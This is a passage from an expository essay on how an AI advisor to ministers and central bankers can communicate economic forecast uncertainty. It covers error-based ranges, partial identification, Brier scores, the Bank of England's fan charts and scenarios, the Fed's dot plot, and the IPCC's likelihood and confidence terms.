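Official statistics have the same gap. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of quarterly growth one month after the quarter ends and revises it repeatedly, yet gives no margin of error for any version. The monthly unemployment report includes margins for sampling error, but Manski notes that they leave out errors from people not answering the survey or answering it wrongly. An advisor that copies an official margin should say which errors it covers.

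### Building a range from past errors

Past forecast errors capture much more than a confidence interval, because every kind of mistake in the table contributed to them. The usual summary is the root mean square error. The forecaster squares each past error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n]

Errors of 0.4, −1.2, 0.6 and −1.4 percentage points give an RMSE of about 1.0. If errors are roughly normal and average zero, 90 percent of outcomes fall within 1.645 RMSEs of the forecast. For a forecast of 2.83 percent with an RMSE of 1.0, the 90 percent range is 2.83 ± 1.645, or about 1.2 to 4.5 percent.

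CBO (2023) used this method for its five-year forecast of 1.9 percent annual growth and gave a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. The same errors imply a 90 percent range of about −0.2 to 4.0 percent. Readers easily mistake a two-thirds range for the limits of what could happen, so the advisor should always state the probability with the range.

The method requires the RMSE, but many agencies publish the average absolute error, which is smaller. If errors are normally distributed, multiplying the average absolute error by 1.25 gives the RMSE, so if the "typical error" of 1.0 were an average absolute error, the range would widen to roughly 0.8 to 4.9 percent. The past errors must come from forecasts made as far ahead as the current one. A short record also calls for a wider range. With only five past errors, the multiplier should be about 2.0 instead of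 1.645. If forecasters regularly miss in one direction, the range should shift to correct for it. CBO, for instance, has overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time.

Recessions cause the most trouble because they produce a few very large forecast errors that would be almost impossible under a normal curve. With forty or more past errors, an advisor can use the errors themselves instead, dropping the most extreme 5 percent at each end. Neither method accounts for changes unlike any in the record. If the government has just adopted a trade policy with no recent precedent, the advisor should widen the range by judgement and say that it has done so.

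### How far to round

With a range of 1.2 to 4.5 percent, a minister learns nothing from the difference between 2.83 and 2.8. Rounding to steps of size *u* moves a forecast by anything up to *u*/2 in either direction. If every shift in that interval is equally likely, rounding adds *u*²/12 to the average squared error, so

typical error after rounding = √(RMSE² + u²/12)

With an RMSE of 1.0, rounding to the nearest 0.1 raises the typical error to 1.0004, to the nearest 0.5 raises it to 1.01, and to the nearest whole number raises it to 1.04. A sensible rule is to round to the largest convenient step that is no more than half the RMSE, which increases the typical error by about 1 percent at most. The advisor then writes "about 3 percent, with a 90 percent chance of being between 1 and 4.5 percent".

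Under the same rule, CBO's projected deficit of $1,996 billion becomes "about $2.0 trillion". The average past error of 1.1 percent of GDP is roughly $330 billion in today's economy. That implies a root-mean-square error of about $400 billion, so the projection is rounded to the nearest $100 billion.

An AI advisor should round only at the end of a calculation, since errors from rounding at every stage can build up. It should also give a separate typical error for the difference between two policies. If a model forecasts growth of 2.83 percent with a tax cut and 2.43 percent without it, an oil shock would shift both forecasts but leave the 0.4-point difference mostly intact. Rounding each forecast to the nearest half point before subtracting would turn that 0.4 into 0.5.

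When a decision depends on a threshold, the probability of reaching it is better than a rounded forecast. A minister whose spending plans need growth of at least 3 percent might take "about 3 percent" as good news. But if the forecast is 2.83 percent with an RMSE of 1.0, the chance of reaching 3 percent is only about 43 percent.

### Bounds from weak assumptions

New policies often have no record of past errors. Manski's alternative is to work out the range of answers that the data allow under assumptions weak enough to believe, a method called *partial identification*.

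Suppose 500 of 1,000 unemployed people choose to take a training course. A year later, 300 of those 500 have jobs, compared with 200 of the 500 who didn't take it. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate that training raises employment by 20 percentage points, from 40 to 60 percent. But nobody knows how the trained people would have done without the course, or how the others would have done with it.

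If everyone had trained, the 300 would still have jobs, and anywhere from none to all of the other 500 might, so employment would be between 30 and 80 percent. By the same reasoning, it would be between 20 and 70 percent if nobody had trained. The effect of training is therefore between 30 − 70 = −40 points and 80 − 20 = +60 points. Each further assumption narrows that range.

| Assumptions | Effect on employment |
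|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 points |
| Training never costs anyone a job | 0 to +60 points |
| As above, and people who chose training would have done at least as well as the others, with or without it | 0 to +20 points |
| The two groups were alike apart from the training | +20 points |

The third row is plausible if keener jobseekers signed up, because some of the 20-point gap would then reflect their keenness. The second row could fail to hold if people stop looking for work while they study. A larger sample would not help, because every row would stay the same with 100,000 people and the same percentages.

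Manski calls this layered analysis, and with Daniel Nagin he applied it to young offenders in Utah. If judges chose sentences to minimise reoffending, the data implied that locking up all young offenders would lead to more crime than treating them all outside institutions. If judges locked up only the higher-risk offenders, the data implied the opposite. Two teams that each adopted one of these assumptions could have confidently published contradictory findings. Manski and Nagin instead showed that the conclusion depends on how judges behave, which researchers can investigate.

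### When the range is too wide to decide

A range is too wide to guide a decision when it contains the switching value, the effect at which a policy's benefits equal its costs. Suppose a minister is told that a training program would raise employment by 0 to 20 points. If the program must raise employment by 25 points to be worth its cost, she should not fund it, because even the top of the range is too low. If it must raise employment by only 5 points, the range includes both good and bad outcomes, and she needs more information to decide.

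An advisor can still rule out some options. If a second course costs the same and gets more people into work under every assumption, the first is *dominated*, and the minister can reject it whatever its true effect. The advisor can also tell her which assumption matters most, which here is how alike the two groups were. The course is worth funding if they were alike, but not if keenness explains the whole gap between them.

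The advisor can also work through a decision rule. Under *minimax regret*, the minister picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. If she trains everyone and the effect is zero, she wastes the equivalent of 5 points. If she trains nobody and the effect is 20, she misses a net gain of 15. Training 75 percent of people limits the shortfall to 3.75 either way (0.75 × 5, or 0.25 × 15). If she picks that 75 percent by lottery, she will also have a fair comparison group next year. Under *maximin*, a more cautious rule based only on the worst outcome of each option, she would train nobody. Choosing between the rules is a value judgement, so the advisor should show her both results.

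### Checking the ranges afterwards

A forecaster's 90 percent ranges may not contain 90 percent of outcomes. The simplest check is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. About 18 of every 20 outcomes should fall inside 90 percent ranges. In a sample of 20, a well-calibrated forecaster would get 16 or fewer by chance about 13 percent of the time, but 14 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time. Coverage alone is easy to game, because a forecaster who gives extremely wide ranges nine times and an extremely narrow one the tenth time will still score 90 percent. Among forecasters with good coverage, the one with the narrowest ranges is the most useful.

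For yes-or-no events, such as a recession, the standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 90 percent and is right 70 percent of the time scores

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

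Someone who says 70 percent about the same events scores 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Saying 50 percent every time also scores 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster does no better than someone who claims no knowledge of the events. If events happen with frequency q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes.

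The first term depends on how predictable the events are, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If recessions begin in 10 percent of years, anyone who says "10 percent" every year will score 0.09 without any skill. A fair test of economists or AI models gives every forecaster the same questions.

Neither check works directly on the effect of a policy, because nobody sees the economy both with and without the policy. But an advisor that recommends a tax cut can also forecast something the minister will see, such as a 90 percent range for next year's income tax receipts, and record how often such ranges contain the actual figure.

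## Central forecasts, fan charts and scenarios at central banks

The Bank of England has published ranges around its inflation forecasts for thirty years, but it has lost confidence in the fan chart, its best-known way of showing them. In November 2025 it changed whose forecast it published. In April 2026 it published no central forecast, and by July it had resumed publishing one.

A *central forecast* is a single path that a forecaster presents as the most likely or average outcome under stated assumptions. A *scenario* is a path that would follow if named conditions held, with or without a probability attached. A *fan chart* shows a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands that widen further into the future.

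### How the Bank built its fan

The central path gave the most likely inflation rate in each future quarter. The width of the bands was based mainly on the Bank's past forecast errors, though the Monetary Policy Committee could widen or narrow them. The committee could also skew the fan. If it thought oil prices were more likely to jump than slump, for example, it made the bands above the central path wider than those below. The whole fan covered 90 percent of outcomes.

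An ordinary normal curve can't lean, because both halves have the same spread. The Bank therefore used the *two-piece normal distribution*, which joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another. The halves meet at the most likely value, m, and at the same height. If the spread is σ₁ below m and σ₂ above it, then

chance of exceeding m = σ₂ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂)

mean = m + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

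Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2.0 percent, with a spread of 0.8 below and 1.2 above. The chance that inflation exceeds 2.0 percent is 1.2 ÷ 2.0, or 60 percent. The mean is 2.0 + 0.80 × 0.4, or about 2.3 percent. The median, which inflation is equally likely to be above or below, is about 2.25 percent. An advisor who reports "2 percent" gives the most likely value, but a minister will probably assume that inflation is as likely to be lower as higher.

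The skew matters more in the tails of the distribution. The Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point from the 2 percent target. In this example, the chance of a letter is 24 percent for high inflation and 8 percent for low inflation. With a spread of 1.0 on both sides, each chance would be 16 percent.

### The case against the fan

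UK inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former US Federal Reserve chair, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank had forecast about as well as other central banks and British private forecasters, but he made twelve recommendations, including dropping the fan charts. He argued that the charts had weak conceptual foundations, added little that the Bank couldn't tell people more directly, and attracted little public attention.

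Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to publish scenarios alongside its central forecast. A fan chart shows how uncertain the forecast is but not why, so a reader can't tell whether the danger is a gas shortage or a wage spiral. A scenario describes a specific danger. The Bank can also use it to explain its reaction function, meaning how it would change interest rates if that danger arose.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It conceded that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but left open whether scenarios could replace them. It also expected that the committee would have less time for the central forecast if it spent more on scenarios.

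Alan Taylor, an economist on the Monetary Policy Committee, defends the fan chart in his June speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argues that its bad reputation came mostly from its inputs. The central path or the skew was sometimes wrong, and the Bank mixed statistics on past errors with ad hoc judgement. He adds that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", because the uncertainty remains even when nobody draws it.

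Both men have a point, but the disagreement is easier to settle for an AI advisor than it was for the Bank. Bernanke's complaints are partly about a chart meant for a mass audience. An advisor has one reader, who can ask how likely inflation is to pass 3 percent and be told "about 24 percent". The advisor needs the distribution to answer that, but not the chart. Bernanke's complaint about foundations is harder to answer, because the 24 percent is only as reliable as the spread and skew behind it, and somebody chose the skew by judgement.

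### How much of the 2022 error came from the assumptions

Every central forecast rests on *conditioning assumptions*, which are paths for things the forecaster takes as given, such as energy prices, exchange rates and interest rates. When a forecast fails, either the assumptions or the model was wrong. Bernanke wanted the Bank's staff to explain their significant errors, particularly those not caused by wrong assumptions.

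The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests how much of the error in the August 2021 forecast came from its assumptions. That forecast had inflation heading back towards 2 percent by the end of 2022. Staff replaced the assumed paths for energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate, fiscal policy and other countries' export prices with what actually happened, and ran the same models again. According to Taylor, changes in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, together with other global factors, explain much of the peak error. He objects to blaming the forecasters for this, because it judges their forecast against conditions different from the ones it assumed.

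That defence covers less than it seems to. Part of the "global factors" is an extra effect of export prices that the 2021 models did not produce even with the correct prices. Staff estimated this effect afterwards from the details of the inflation figures, so it looks like model error. A minister also has to deal with the actual inflation whether the model or its assumptions were wrong, so her range must allow for wrong assumptions too. The breakdown can still help her decide whether to distrust the model next time or to watch the gas market.

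Taylor is more critical of the Bank's assumption that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. Investors demand extra compensation for the risk of lending for longer, so market rates for future years tend to be higher than the rates investors expect. A forecast that uses market rates therefore tends to assume tighter policy than investors expect, which lowers predicted inflation in the second and third years. The forecast then needed extra demand to keep inflation near 2 percent, and part of that demand came from a predicted recovery in household spending and investment that did not happen. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank's errors were persistently in one direction, and it repeatedly lowered its inflation forecasts and raised its unemployment forecasts.

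Investors also read the forecast as a signal about policy. If it showed inflation ending up below 2 percent, assuming interest rates followed the market's path, they concluded that the committee wanted lower rates than the market expected. The committee knew this and sometimes adjusted its forecast to avoid sending the wrong signal. An AI advisor that quotes such a forecast only as a prediction therefore omits that it was partly a hint about policy.

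### The forecast that disappeared in April 2026

The Bank of England's central forecast used to represent the Monetary Policy Committee's "best collective judgement", which in practice often meant close to a consensus. In November 2025, the Bank replaced it with a view that a majority of members shared, and presented scenarios alongside it (Pepperstone, *November 2025 BoE Review*, 2025). The table shows the forms the Bank has used since then and the votes that accompanied them.

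| 2026 report | Projections | Vote on the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| February | Central forecast and scenarios | 5–4 to hold at 3.75%, minority for a cut |
| April | Three scenarios, no central forecast | 8–1 to hold, one for a rise |
| July | Central forecast and scenarios | 6–3 to hold, minority for a rise |
| November | Central forecast and two scenarios | 8–1 to raise to 4%, one for 4.25% |

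In February the Bank of England expected inflation to reach its 2 percent target in April and stay near it. Then war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies. Inflation in April was 2.8 percent, and Taylor attributes almost all of the miss to energy. The committee decided that nobody could responsibly name a most likely path for energy prices, so the Bank's April report set out three scenarios instead. They differ mainly in how high energy prices go and for how long, and in the size of the *second-round effects*, which occur when workers and firms respond to higher energy prices by raising wages and other prices.

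In Scenario A, oil and gas prices follow the paths that futures markets implied, households cut spending more than usual, and there are no second-round effects. In Scenario B, energy prices stay higher for longer and second-round effects are modest. In both, inflation peaks at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of 2026 and returns to about 2 percent or just below. In Scenario C, energy prices rise sharply and stay high, and second-round effects are much stronger. Inflation peaks at over 6 percent at the start of 2027 and is still around 2.5 percent at the end of the three years.

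The Bank also calculated the interest rates that simple policy rules would prescribe in each scenario. In Scenario C, these rates were well above what the market expected. But the Bank acknowledged that the rules assume everybody knows which scenario is coming. The committee had to set one rate without knowing this, and held it at 3.75 percent.

### Taylor's nine boxes

Taylor noticed that energy prices and second-round effects both rise across the three scenarios, from A to C, so a reader can't tell how much of the extra inflation comes from each. He arranged the scenarios in a three-by-three table and added two more. Scenario T, for "traditional", is roughly what the Bank would have published as its central forecast in April. Scenario M comes from a speech by his colleague Megan Greene.

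| Energy prices | No second-round effects | The Bank's usual judgement | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the futures market | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise sharply and stay high | | | C |

He then plotted all nine combinations, using rough calculations. The rows account for nearly all the differences in inflation in the first year, and the columns matter only from the second year. Anyone who waited a year for evidence would therefore learn a lot about the energy shock but very little about whether wages were about to follow. In November, nine months into the conflict, the committee still found only limited evidence of second-round effects. It raised the rate anyway, because it judged that enough pressure was on the way.

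According to Taylor, Bank staff set energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile. Option prices implied about a 5 percent chance of energy costs at least that high. An AI advisor that wrote "the Bank sees a 5 percent chance of inflation above 6 percent" would be wrong for several reasons. The 5 percent comes from option prices, which tend to overstate the odds of disasters because people pay extra for insurance. It also covers only energy prices, while Scenario C needs strong second-round effects as well. If those followed in half of such cases, the chance of both would be 2.5 percent. Inflation could also reach 6 percent by a route that isn't in the table.

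Taylor's larger claim is that scenarios can't do without a central forecast. He writes a forecast as F = f(D; M), where D stands for the data and assumptions that go in and M for the model. A scenario changes one or both, so to a first approximation

dF = f_D dD + f_M dM

The first term is the effect of different inputs, and the second is the effect of a different model. On this account, every scenario is a departure from some baseline, so an error in the baseline affects all of them.

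Taylor's claim is too strong as a point about computation. Staff can feed Scenario C's energy prices into a model and get the resulting inflation without first deciding what is most likely. Errors shared by all the scenarios, such as a wrong estimate of the economy's spare capacity, would come from the model whether or not anyone published a baseline. Taylor is more persuasive about readers, who supply their own baseline if they aren't given one. He cites the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one as the forecast. In April the middle one was Scenario B, which nobody had offered as the most likely path.

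The scenarios have since proved a better guide than the baseline. Scenario T lay between A and B, so a traditional forecast in April would presumably have had inflation peaking above 3.5 percent. After a ceasefire in June, Bank staff lowered the expected peak to 3.25 percent. The conflict then flared up again, and by November the Bank expected inflation of around 5 percent in mid-2027. Only Scenario C in the April report had inflation rising close to that level. A fan chart wide enough to reflect the uncertainty would also have shown that inflation could go that high, but not why.

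### What the Bank publishes now

In its November report, the Bank of England again leads with a central projection, which staff proposed and a majority of the committee accepted as "a reasonable baseline". In the projection, energy prices follow the futures market and decline over time, and second-round effects add an average of a little over half a percentage point to inflation in the second half of the forecast.

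Two scenarios accompany the central projection. In the "adverse inflation" scenario, energy prices jump again and stay high, with much stronger second-round effects. In the "weaker demand" scenario, energy prices are the same as in the central projection, but households and firms can no longer absorb the higher costs. Spending weakens and no second-round effects appear. Each scenario still changes two things at once, so Taylor's complaint about the April report applies here too.

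The interest rate rules prescribe materially higher rates in the adverse scenario than in the central projection. In the weaker demand scenario, they prescribe similar rates at first and lower ones later. A committee member therefore needs to assess the risk from gas prices before voting this month, but can assess the risk of weak demand later.

### The Federal Reserve's dots

The Federal Reserve shows disagreement about interest rates more directly. Four times a year since 2012 it has published the *dot plot*, a chart on which each policymaker's anonymous dots show an interest rate for the end of the current year and each of the next few years. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?*, a New York Fed staff report, describes the dots as assessments of the *appropriate* path of interest rates, so each one combines a forecast of the economy with a view of what the Fed should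 do.

The June 2026 plot had 18 dots for 19 policymakers because the new chair, Kevin Warsh, did not submit one. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reported that nine policymakers thought rates would have to rise by the end of the year, eight wanted to hold them at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, and one wanted a cut. Six of the nine expected more than one quarter-point rise.

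News reports usually reduce the dots to their median. With 18 dots, the median is the average of the middle two, and in June one of those was a hold and the other a single rise. The median was therefore 3.75 percent, halfway between them. Warsh's dot would have moved it to one or the other. An AI advisor that reports "the Fed expects 3.75 percent" would hide an almost even split and give a number that nobody had submitted.

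The dots also don't show why policymakers disagree. The Fed publishes their forecasts for inflation and unemployment too, but, as Saphir notes, a reader can't match each policymaker's forecasts to their dot. The reader therefore can't tell whether two policymakers differ in their forecasts or in λ, the weight they put on unemployment. The dots also don't show which policymakers are among the twelve who have a vote.

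Warsh objects instead that publishing a path ties policymakers to it when the economy changes, though he encouraged his colleagues to go on submitting dots. Some new evidence supports him. In *Fed Communication and Market Attention*, Milo (2026) studied more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters and found that Fed communications improved their forecasts of the Fed's own interest rate but worsened their forecasts of the economy, apparently because they spent more time studying the Fed and less studying the data. The same could happen to an AI advisor. If it takes its view of the economy from the central bank's publications, a central banker who consults it for a second opinion will get her own forecast back.

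In June Warsh set up a task force to review how the Fed communicates. According to 杨, in *美联储主席沃什重磅出手*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, one of its leaders is Mervyn King, the former Bank of England governor who created the report in which the fan charts appeared. The task force was due to finish by the end of 2026 and apparently has not reported yet, and the Fed has kept the dots for now. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, announced in October that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would discuss strategy and set no interest rate, but he did not mention the review.

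### Disagreement with names attached

The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted. In July, for example, Catherine Mann joined Megan Greene and Huw Pill in voting for a rise, as LiveSquawk's *BoE Holds Rates as Hawks Gain Another Member* reported. However, the votes don't always show how much members disagree about future rates. In November, the vote was 8–1 and all nine members wanted a higher rate, but ActionForex's *BoE Hikes to 4% as Inflation Forecast Nears 5%, but MPC Divides* (2026) reports that they differed over how much further rates might have to go.

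Since November 2025 the minutes have also included a paragraph from each member explaining their own reasons. Taylor mentions differences over how likely the scenarios are, how much they matter and how to manage the risks. How a member would manage the risks depends partly on how bad she thinks it would be to raise rates needlessly.

One can learn much more from Taylor's and Greene's speeches than from their votes. Taylor puts the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates the economy nor slows it, at 3 percent. In June he therefore considered a rate of 3.75 percent already restrictive, and he expected the weak job market to limit wage growth. In Greene's Scenario M, wages and prices respond more strongly than in Scenario B to the same energy shock. An AI advisor could summarise part of their difference by saying that they disagree about which column of the table describes Britain. It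 could then look for evidence on that, such as the Bank's survey in which firms expected higher inflation but no matching rise in wages. This openness makes it harder for the committee to give the public a single message, as Taylor concedes.

### Sweden and the euro area

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes its own path for its interest rate, with a range around it. Taylor would like the Bank of England to consider something similar, so that its forecast no longer depends on market rates and the risk premium they contain. The usual objection is that the Bank's nine rate-setters can't agree on a path. Taylor replies that they already use the market's path without agreeing on it.

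The European Central Bank keeps a library of scenarios and reviews it continuously, so policymakers can use one quickly when a new risk appears. An AI advisor could easily do the same. Scenarios prepared in advance are also harder to slant, because their writers don't yet know which policy the scenarios will support.

### Matching the format to the question

| Question to the AI advisor | What to use | What to add |
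|---|---|---|
| "What should I base my budget on?" | A central forecast | The assumptions behind it and a range |
| "How likely is inflation above 3 percent?" | The distribution behind a fan chart | Which parts come from past errors and which from judgement |
| "What if gas prices double?" | A scenario, changing one thing at a time | The chance of it, or the chance at which the decision changes |
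| "Where are interest rates going?" | A published rate path or the dots | How the views are spread, and how quickly they have changed before |
| "Why is the committee divided?" | Votes and members' own paragraphs | Whether the members differ over forecasts or over goals |

Most decisions need two of these formats together. A finance minister writing a budget needs a central forecast because the budget must use a single set of figures, but she also needs scenarios that show what would make that forecast badly wrong.

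Scenarios without probabilities can still guide a decision if the advisor works out the probability at which the best choice changes. Suppose a central banker has to hold or raise her interest rate, and either a mild or a severe energy scenario will follow. Using her own weights on inflation and unemployment, the advisor calculates a loss for each combination. In the mild scenario, holding has a loss of 1 and raising a loss of 2. In the severe one, holding has a loss of 9 and raising a loss of 4. If p is the chance of the severe scenario, the expected losses are

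holding: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 9 = 1 + 8p

raising: (1 − p) × 2 + p × 4 = 2 + 2p

They are equal when p is one in six, or about 17 percent. A banker who gives the severe scenario a 5 percent chance should hold, and one who gives it a 30 percent chance should raise. Neither needs to know the exact probability, only whether it is above or below 17 percent.

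## The IPCC's words for confidence and likelihood, applied to economics

A central banker who knows that her threshold is 17 percent still needs a probability to compare with it. For many economic claims, nobody has a probability worth stating, only studies of uneven quality. Climate researchers have the same problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their work for 195 governments, developed the best-known vocabulary for dealing with it.

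In the IPCC's first report, only the working group on physical climate science used formal uncertainty language, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the panel. The other two working groups cover the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. As late as the 2007 report, each group could choose its own approach. An outside review recommended a common approach in 2010, and that year the IPCC wrote a short guidance note that it used for its fifth and sixth assessment reports.

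### From evidence to likelihood

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to rate first the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and then the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

Authors use these two ratings to assign a level of *confidence*: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but there is no formula, and two findings with the same pair of ratings can get different levels. Authors must also write a "traceable account" of how they reached their judgement. They then consider a *likelihood*, which is a probability, and give one only if statistics, model results or expert judgement can support it. The rules depend on the finding's two ratings.

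| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

The three boxes without a rule matter in economics, where plenty of findings have middling evidence and divided experts.

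Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. The three terms marked with an asterisk are optional extras from the 2007 report.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
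| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97 percent chance is "likely" as well as "extremely likely". They are also too wide for many decisions. If an advisor calls a severe energy shock "unlikely", the banker can't tell whether its chance is above or below her 17 percent threshold. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full distribution when the information allows it. They also warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is.

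A chain of likely steps may not have a likely outcome. Suppose a tariff is likely to raise inflation, and higher inflation is likely to make the central bank raise interest rates. The chance of both may be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44 percent, so the advisor can't call a rate rise caused by the tariff "likely". A third "likely" step lowers the minimum to 29 percent. The guidance note asks authors to rate each link separately.

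### Why a probability needs a second rating

An economist might put a 90 percent probability on the claim that small businesses would hide less income from the tax authority if a rich country abolished cash, because cash sales are the easiest to hide. But her evidence is thin. No rich country has abolished cash, so she is relying on theory and on indirect evidence such as studies of card payments.

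Twelve recessions began in the United States in the eighty years from 1946 to 2025, so the probability that one will begin in a year picked at random is about 15 percent. That probability is low, but the evidence for it is good, because economists have dated every recession in that period and few of them dispute the list.

The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If a policy worked in nine of the ten places that tried it, one more failure lowers the success rate from 90 to 82 percent. If it worked in 900 of 1,000 places, one more failure lowers the rate to 89.9 percent. A minister has much more reason to run a cheap pilot scheme in the first case.

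The guidance note is not entirely clear on how to handle the cash example. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to have high confidence before they give the probability of an event. But they let authors omit the confidence level only when it is high or very high, which implies that authors may sometimes give a likelihood with lower confidence. IPCC authors do combine "very unlikely" with "medium confidence" in the same sentence. An AI advisor should probably give the number, because the minister will otherwise supply her own, and should state its basis: "about 90 percent, but this rests on theory, because no rich country has tried it."

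### How readers understand the words

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to put numbers on the likelihood terms in sentences from IPCC reports. Their numbers differed from the IPCC's even when they could consult the official table. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported a larger experiment with 25 samples from 24 countries. Readers who saw only the words gave probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Readers who saw the numerical range printed beside each word came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better. An advisor can include the range with little effort, as in "very likely (90–100%)".

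Words can also mislead a reader who combines several forecasts. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig found that people tend to average numerical forecasts, so if two advisors each say "60 percent," people estimate about 60 percent. But if both advisors say "likely," people tend to conclude that the event is very likely. That can be reasonable if the advisors have separate information, but it is a mistake if a minister has asked two chatbots that learned from much the same text.

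Negative words such as "unlikely" can also change what readers conclude from a forecast. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both groups took the phrase to mean a chance of roughly 20 percent, but they drew different conclusions.

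| Response | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the forecast with a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Completed the sentence with an outcome that no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

Most participants answered three test questions about the graph correctly, and they chose impossible outcomes as often as the other participants did, so the last result is not due to misreading the graph.

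Another experiment gave each of 802 people one of four statements about the chance of 3°C of warming, all attributed to the IPCC, and asked how many of 100 scientists would agree. The average answer was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Rewording "unlikely" as "it is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C" did not raise the average, which was 40. The four groups were about equally worried about the projection.

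The effect varies with the subject. It was large for a headline about rising temperatures in Australia and small for one about falling rainfall in Africa. It also shrank or disappeared when the projection was higher than people already expected. Juanchich and colleagues tested British adults on climate forecasts, and finance ministers reading about recessions may react differently. Still, an advisor on a contested question has good reason to avoid "unlikely" if the word makes readers infer a dispute, because the advisor needs to tell them separately how much economists disagree. "There is a 10 to 20 percent chance of a recession" is safer than "a recession is unlikely". "Unlikely" is fine when the advisor wants the reader to set a claim aside.

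### What IPCC authors make of the scales

For *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), Janzwood analysed three IPCC special reports and interviewed their authors. He found that the use of confidence terms had kept growing, but authors were still confused about how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. According to later researchers' summary of his interviews, some authors treated the two as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgement about how good a likelihood estimate was.

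Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC experts in 2018. Of the physical scientists, 81 percent said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53 percent of the social scientists, though only 16 physical scientists answered. The experts also gave probability ranges for phrases that combined a likelihood term with a confidence level. Half of their ranges for "likely, with high confidence" fell within the official 66–100 percent, but only 18 percent did for "likely, with medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the share within the official range fell from 42 percent with high confidence to 20 percent with medium confidence.

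These experts apparently treated confidence as part of the probability, because "medium confidence" moved both ends of their ranges towards 50 percent. This is sensible when a source is doubtful. But if the authors have already widened a range because the evidence is weak, a reader who widens it again counts the same doubt twice. An AI advisor can prevent this by stating whether its range already allows for weak evidence.

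The placement of a confidence rating can also confuse readers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) discusses an IPCC sentence in which the exact warming that would trigger tipping points "remain[s] uncertain", but the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. The sentence ends with "(medium confidence)", and readers can't tell whether the rating applies to both halves or only the second. An advisor should rate one claim per sentence.

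Official scales also give negotiators wording to argue about. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to "dominant" in 2021 because it was not one of the calibrated terms. Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors had written "virtually certain" instead of stating a fact. A finance ministry that demanded a rating for every sentence could expect similar arguments from lobbyists. The guidance note lets authors state findings as plain facts when the evidence is overwhelming, and an AI advisor should do the same.

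The IPCC does not appear to have revised the guidance for its seventh assessment report, which is in preparation. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee wrote for workshops in February and the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note for confidence ratings. One workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments, so the guidance may change. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments approved the 2027 budget in December but again put off agreeing on a timeline for the report.

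### Rating claims about what a policy did

Nobody can observe what a country's emissions would have been without its carbon tax. A hundred studies of the tax may share the same flaw in how they estimate that figure, so counting them is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

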